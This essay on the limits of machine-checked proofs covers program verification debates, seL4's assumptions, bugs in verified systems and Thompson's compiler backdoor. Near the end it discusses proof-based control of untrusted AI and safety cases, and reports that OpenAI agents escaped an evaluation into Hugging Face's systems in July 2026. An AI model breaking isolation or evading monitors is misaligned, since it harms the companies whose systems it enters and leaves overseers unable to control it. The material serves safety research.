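Kripke gave another example that bears on machine-checked proofs. A computer reports that some very large number is prime. If the report is correct, the number is necessarily prime. But someone who believes it because of the printout is relying on the laws of physics and on how the computer was built. The same person could in principle have worked it out with pencil and paper.

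In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by using a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of regions, too much for anyone to verify by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what counts as a proof. In his view, because no person had checked the whole argument, belief in the theorem rested partly on a computer experiment, and mathematicians knew the theorem by experience, as they know facts in physics.

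Tyler Burge defended the opposite view in 1998. He argued that we are entitled to accept what an intelligible source presents as true unless we have a reason not to, and that this entitlement doesn't rest on experience. We need our eyes to read a printout, but they only give us access to the message. Memory plays a similar role in an ordinary long proof. A mathematician on page 40 relies on having proved something on page 3, and we don't usually consider her proof empirical for that reason.

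Tymoczko and Burge could both accept that the four-colour theorem is necessary, but they disagreed about the kind of justification people have for believing it. Burge's comparison with memory is a good reply to the view that relying on a physical process automatically makes knowledge empirical. It gives less support to a robot's proof of its own safety, because the entitlement he describes lapses when there is reason for doubt. The engineer asked for a proof because she wasn't sure the program was trustworthy, so she can't presume that its output is true.

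The engineer can reduce how much she has to assume. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had put the whole proof of the four-colour theorem into a form that a general-purpose proof assistant could check. Mathematicians then no longer had to trust the special programs that Appel and Haken had written, although they still had to trust the proof assistant and the computer it ran on. In the same way, the engineer could check the robot's derivation with a small program that other people wrote, on a computer the robot can't access.

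## From the proved model to the working machine

A safety proof is useful only if the working machine behaves as the proof's axioms describe, and no proof can settle whether it does. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much this limits the value of program verification, the practice of proving that a program meets its specification.

### The dispute over program verification

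In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that verification would fail because nobody would read the proofs. They argued that mathematicians rarely come to believe a theorem by checking a formal derivation. They come to believe it as they explain the proof to colleagues, referees look for mistakes, and others find new proofs or use the theorem in their own work. In one case, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third group had independently reached the American result.

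A program's proof wouldn't get this attention. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof, which no colleague would want to hear about. Real specifications are also long and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. After changing one line of a program, someone might have to start its proof again.

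They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a program can't fail leave out the safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they thought verified programs shouldn't have any.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year. In a later note on the letter, he writes that the paper made some excellent observations but presented a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts for it, though he concedes that there were quite a few naive enthusiasts at the time.

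The objection about reading is much weaker now, because a small program checks the proof and people only have to read the theorem and its assumptions. But another objection from De Millo and colleagues still stands. People's wishes for a program are informal and the program is formal, so at least one step between them has to be informal.

Brian Cantwell Smith wrote about the step from a proved model to a working machine in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

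A proof that the station's program was correct would probably not have exposed the problem. Programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, and the station's model left out the moon. Such a proof shows that two formal descriptions agree, so Cantwell Smith wanted to call it a proof of "relative consistency" instead of correctness. A simulation has the same weakness, since programmers build it from the same model.

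Even a one-line specification can fail to capture what its author wanted. Cantwell Smith's example is a program that takes a number C and must return numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the author then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, so we can prove things about it, but a program running on a computer causes physical events, which we can know about only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of the program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

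In their letter *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that he opposed only the false belief in such a guarantee. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to machines but isn't conclusive.

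One of his examples was a cruise missile that rewrites its own programs on the way to its target. Someone would have to verify each new program during the flight, as the missile wrote it. A Gödel machine is supposed to do this checking itself, but its proofs assume that its axioms about its own hardware are true.

Fetzer's main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program in a given environment can in principle be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, initially quoted this without the words "in any given environment", and a reader objected. Barwise replied that restoring the words doesn't settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the room the computer stands in or a mathematical description of it.

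Barwise thought the whole quarrel came from confusing a thing with a mathematical model of it. Theorems are about the model, and they apply to the thing to the extent that the model fits. He thought this was true of all applied mathematics, and that engineers understand computers better than most things they model. He was less hopeful about modelling a computer's users and surroundings, and called modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison.

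Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a much shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can verify a running program. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the robot moves or it doesn't", then every program on every machine meets it, and the proof takes one step. The refutation succeeds, but this specification rules nothing out. A proof for a specification that rules out some behavior, such as a speed limit, needs some premise about the hardware.

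Although their tone suggests less agreement, both sides accepted that a proof about a machine depends on conditions that people have to check by other means. The practical question is which conditions fail, and neither side had many verified systems to examine.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

One such system is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that manages a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers announced a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof also implies that the code has no errors of certain common kinds, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

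The proof that the delivery robot's program caps its speed commands depends on the planner being unable to alter the cap. The engineer could run the planner and the cap as separate programs and rely on seL4 to keep the planner out of the cap's memory.

The developers publish what they rely on themselves. The table follows seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
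| The hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | A programmer made a mistake |
| The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a proper initial state | A programmer made a mistake |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A faulty or overheated chip, tampering, a cosmic ray |
| The kernel manages the processor's fast temporary memory correctly | A mistake in the assembly code |
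| The developers have listed every condition for the kernel's own use of memory to be safe | They overlooked one |
| No other device writes directly to memory, or any that does so behaves properly | A faulty driver for a device such as a network card |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | Secrets leak through the timing of operations |

The last assumption applies only to the proof that secrets don't leak, and the developers know it is false. The proof is still valid, but only for the channels in the model. An engineer who reads "proved confidential" without the list of assumptions would wrongly believe that the proof covers every channel.

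seL4 also assumes that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly. The developers think the assumptions in the table are much more likely to cause trouble. So the one question that a theory can't answer about itself, whether it is consistent, is among the smaller worries of engineers who use such proofs.

In 2009 the developers also had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, made no mistakes. For some processors, automatic tools now prove that the machine code matches the C, although two of those tools offer less assurance than the proof assistant. The developers have also proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct. They believe that further proofs could in principle remove every assumption in the table, but that the proofs would always rest on some assumption about the physical world.

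The engineer also has to check that the proof covers her configuration. According to seL4, not every property holds for every processor type and setting, and users may expect the kernel to have properties that nobody has proved.

### Where verified systems failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the conditions that fail in practice. They examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which must keep copies of data on several servers in agreement. They read the code, fed the systems damaged network traffic and files, and found 16 bugs.

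| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It didn't require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool pass an incorrect program |
| "Shim" code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | A request that arrived in pieces crashed the server |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

In the last example, Verdi's programmers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a whole request. When the network delivered only part of a request at first, the server tried to interpret the fragment and crashed. Another Verdi bug let a user hide a second command inside a request, and other requests then returned the wrong values.

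Chapar's algorithm was correct, but it was designed for a reliable network, and Chapar's servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one, so a user might see the reply to a question and then find that the question had disappeared.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for mistakes in the proved protocols. They found none, whereas mature systems of the same kind without proofs have many. This is good evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover. The sample is small, though, and all three systems were research prototypes. The study also excluded hardware and operating system faults, so it can't show how often those occur.

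All the bugs were at the boundary between proved and unproved parts, which is usually only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for this boundary that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. In the robot, this boundary is the code that passes the capped command to the motors. If the motor driver read a command of 2 metres per second as 2 metres per tenth of a second, the robot would move at 20 metres per second even though the proof still held.

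### Proof checkers that verify themselves

Two of the bugs above could make a verification tool accept an incorrect program, which is a reason to want a proof that the tool itself is correct. Several groups have proved properties of proof checkers using methods close to the checkers' own. Because of the second incompleteness theorem, each group had to assume more than the checker's own logic or prove something weaker than its soundness.

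John Harrison wrote HOL Light, a proof assistant whose trusted core is only about 400 lines of code. In 2006 he used it to prove that its own logic is consistent without the axiom that there are infinitely many objects. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a larger infinite collection. His proofs covered an idealised version of the core that omits the rules for introducing definitions, not the code that the computer runs.

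Jared Davis took a different approach with Milawa, which he described in 2009. Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only long, detailed proofs. A user can replace it with a checker that takes bigger steps, after proving that every theorem the new checker accepts can also be proved in the original system. Davis built a series of checkers this way, each verified by the one before.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from upgrading its checker, because Milawa proves only that the new checker accepts nothing beyond what the old rules could prove. It never has to prove that its own theorems are true. The robot could upgrade its own proof checker in the same way any number of times. If the original rules were unsound, though, every later checker could be unsound too.

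Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4, another proof assistant with a stronger logic than Milawa's, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the machine code running Milawa follows that logic. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light verified in the same way. They proved that every theorem Candle's machine code produces is true, assuming there is a collection of sets large enough to interpret the logic.

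Lean is a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. In 2019, Mario Carneiro gave an ordinary mathematical proof that Lean's rules are consistent if the standard axioms of set theory, plus axioms saying that certain very large infinite sets exist, are consistent. In 2024 he described a checker for Lean, written in Lean, that could process Lean's main library of mathematics. He had begun to prove that the checker follows Lean's rules, but parts of the proof were unfinished.

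| Project | What the proof shows | Extra assumption | How far down it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | The core rules don't lead to a contradiction | A larger infinite collection | An idealised version of the source code |
| Milawa, by its own methods | The new checker accepts only what the old rules could prove | None | Source code |
| Milawa, in HOL4 | What it proves is true | The stronger logic of HOL4 | Machine code |
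| Candle | What it proves is true | A large enough collection of sets | Machine code |
| Lean, in Lean | The checker follows Lean's rules (unfinished) | Very large infinite sets, to show that the rules are consistent | Source code |

Few mathematicians would worry about the extra assumptions. Ordinary programming mistakes are far more common than contradictions in logic, so it matters more which layers of software and hardware a proof covers, and none of the proofs covers the processor.

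### Thompson's compiler

A proof about source code leaves another gap, which Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in a 1984 lecture. An attacker could alter a compiler so that it leaves out step 3, the speed cap, whenever it translates the robot's program. The engineer would still find the cap in the source code every time she read it.

She might find the trick by reading the compiler's source code. To prevent this, Thompson's attacker takes advantage of the fact that programmers usually translate a new version of a compiler with the old version. The attacker adds a second trick, which makes the altered compiler insert both tricks into any compiler it translates. The attacker can then restore the original source code, and every new version will still contain the tricks, although no source file shows them.

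The proof that program p keeps to the speed limit is still correct, but the robot runs a different program. A proof that reaches machine code closes this gap, which is one reason to want the automatic checks on seL4's compiled code. David Wheeler worked out a test that takes less work. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with what the suspect compiler produces from that source code. Under suitable conditions the two files should match exactly, so the tricks would show up as a difference unless both compilers contained the same ones. Neither method would detect a processor that skipped step 3.

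### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only way to control AI systems much more capable than people. Testers can't anticipate everything such a system might try, but no system, however clever, can do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, so people could ask a powerful AI they don't trust to write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. They would run the program only if a small checker they trust accepted the proof.

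This is a good answer to the worry that the AI might write a false proof. But it makes the specification more important, because a capable system can search for programs that meet the specification in ways nobody wanted, like the program that factors 14 into 1 and 14. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted to extend the guarantee to hardware, with chips that run only proof-carrying code and erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them.

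David Dalrymple and colleagues, who included Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a general design in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings,
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

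The proof may be about probabilities. It might show, for example, that the chance of a certain harm is below one in a million. No verifier can decide every case, but the designers can reject any system for which their verifier finds no proof.

Suppose the specification is that the robot must never touch a person while it is moving. The world model could say that the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, begins to brake within 0.1 seconds and then slows by at least 2 metres per second every second. It also says that people approach at no more than 1.5 metres per second. The verifier can then calculate how far away a person must be when the robot detects her:

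- The robot covers 0.2 metres before it brakes and 1 metre while braking.
- This takes 1.1 seconds, in which the person covers at most 1.65 metres.
- The robot therefore needs 0.2 + 1 + 1.65 = 2.85 metres.

If the robot always detects people at 2.85 metres and brakes at once, it will stop before it touches anyone. The model limits how fast people can move but doesn't predict where they will go. On a wet floor where the robot slows half as quickly, the same calculation gives 5.35 metres, so a robot that waits until 2.85 metres may hit someone even though its certificate is still as valid as before.

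Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, so these proposals could at best give guarantees about an approximation of the physical world. He also argued that the dangers people most want to rule out are the hardest to model. Proving that a new strand of DNA is harmless, for instance, would require a far better model of the human body than biologists have. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve fast enough to solve these problems before it became dangerous.

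He pointed out that a proof about a physical machine is not portable in the way a proof about a program is. Anyone with a checker can confirm in minutes that a program carries a valid proof. But someone has to go and inspect a machine to confirm that it matches its description, and keep inspecting it in case it changes.

Part of the reply is that the model needn't be precise if it errs on the safe side. The stopping calculation needs only an upper limit on how fast people move, so it doesn't have to predict what they will do. Designers can also choose machines that are easy to describe, and add a monitor that switches to a simpler, slower controller when the world stops matching the model. In the robot, a wheel sensor that detects a slippery floor could trigger the switch.

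A designer may also be able to guarantee something narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list doesn't require a model of the human body. But people still have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof doesn't cover their judgement. So the replies to Dickson's objections work best for machines with a narrow job, while the objections are strongest for a general assistant whose sentences can affect the world in ways nobody can list.

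Part of what Tegmark and Omohundro expected has happened. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checkable proofs in Lean for three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, although people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Early proofs about neural networks were modest. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved properties of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The properties concerned the advice a network gives for certain inputs, not whether aircraft collide.

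The British research agency ARIA has funded work on world models and verifiers through its Safeguarded AI programme. But the companies that train the most capable models still relied on other methods in 2026, as their own safety documents show.

### Safety cases

In other dangerous industries, engineers usually present a safety case instead of a proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems use such arguments to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

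A safety case can include a proof, but it also has to give reasons for believing the proof's assumptions. For the robot, it might contain the theorem about program p, a record of who installed p, and measurements of how fast the robot brakes on wet floors. A critic can challenge each of these separately.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

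The guidelines concern alignment training, containment and monitoring. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, developers should

- avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks,
- track whether it recognises that it is being tested,
- let versions of it attack its own isolated environment to find gaps,
- keep records of its actions that nobody can alter, and
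- pause a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm.

They apply only to training by reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, they supply evidence about the assumptions but no theorem that rests on them. The evidence may be the more urgent half of the work, since a theorem is of little use while its assumptions are in doubt.

One assumption that has already failed is isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

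By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was training its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. A successful attempt shows where the isolation fails, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the isolation works, because the models may not have tried their hardest, or a later model may find a way out that they missed.

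### Five assumptions at 1 per cent each

Suppose the engineer has a valid-looking proof that the robot never moves faster than two metres per second, and that it rests on five assumptions:

1. The checker accepted the proof because the proof is valid and its axioms are consistent.
2. The robot's memory holds the program that the proof is about.
3. The processor carries out instructions as the axioms describe.
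4. Nothing except this program can send commands to the motors.
5. The robot never moves faster than the command it receives.

She thinks that each has a 1 per cent chance of being false. Adding these up, as in the error budget for updates, gives an upper bound on the chance that at least one is false:

1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 5%.

This bound holds however the assumptions are related. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. If the five can only be false together, through a single cause such as a dishonest supplier, the probability is 1 per cent.

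The chance that the guarantee doesn't apply is at most 5 per cent. The chance that the robot will speed may be lower, because a robot with a faulty processor may still keep to its limit. If the engineer had already concluded from road tests that the chance of speeding was 2 per cent, a bound of 5 per cent wouldn't improve on that. She would have to make the assumptions more likely to hold before she could learn anything new from the proof.

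Each assumption needs its own kind of test.

| Assumption | A test that could lower its 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| Valid proof | Run a second checker, written by other people, on another computer |
| Right program | Copy the robot's memory and compare it with the proved program bit by bit |
| Processor | Run known calculations at the highest and lowest working temperatures |
| No other commands | Disconnect the main controller and try to move the motors through every other connection |
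| Actual speed | Time the robot between two chalk marks, on the flat and on the steepest ramp |

Suppose the memory test catches nine wrong programs out of ten and never raises a false alarm. Of 10,000 robots, 100 have the wrong program. The test catches 90 of them, which leaves 10 among the 9,910 that pass. If her robot passes, the chance that it has the wrong program falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and the bound falls from 5 to about 4.1 per cent. If she tests all five assumptions this well and the robot passes every test, the bound falls to about 0.5 per cent.

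Spreading the effort across several assumptions is usually better. A perfect test of one assumption still leaves a bound of 4 per cent, whereas five tests of different assumptions, each catching only half the faults, would bring it down to about 2.5 per cent. Repeating a test helps only if it might catch something it missed before. If the memory test always overlooks the same hidden region, a hundred passes give no more assurance than one.

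Some checks wouldn't lower the bound. A second proof from the same axioms depends on the same claims about the processor and the motors. A simulation built from those axioms would agree with them even if they were wrong. Proving one of the assumptions can help, as seL4's developers found with the compiler, but it replaces that assumption with others, and the gain depends on how much more reliable those are.

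The engineer also needs some basis for the figure of 1 per cent. If she inspects 299 robots, picked at random from a large fleet, and all have the right program, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the fleet have the wrong one. (If the rate were 1 per cent, a sample of that size would contain no faulty robots less than 5 per cent of the time.) For an assumption such as the consistency of the axioms, she has nothing to sample, so the figure is a judgement.

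The calculation also leaves out any assumption she hasn't thought of. The designers at Thule could have tested every item on their list without learning about the moon. The best way to find a missing assumption is to run the robot in the building where it will work, at first behind barriers and at low speed, with a speedometer that doesn't depend on its software.
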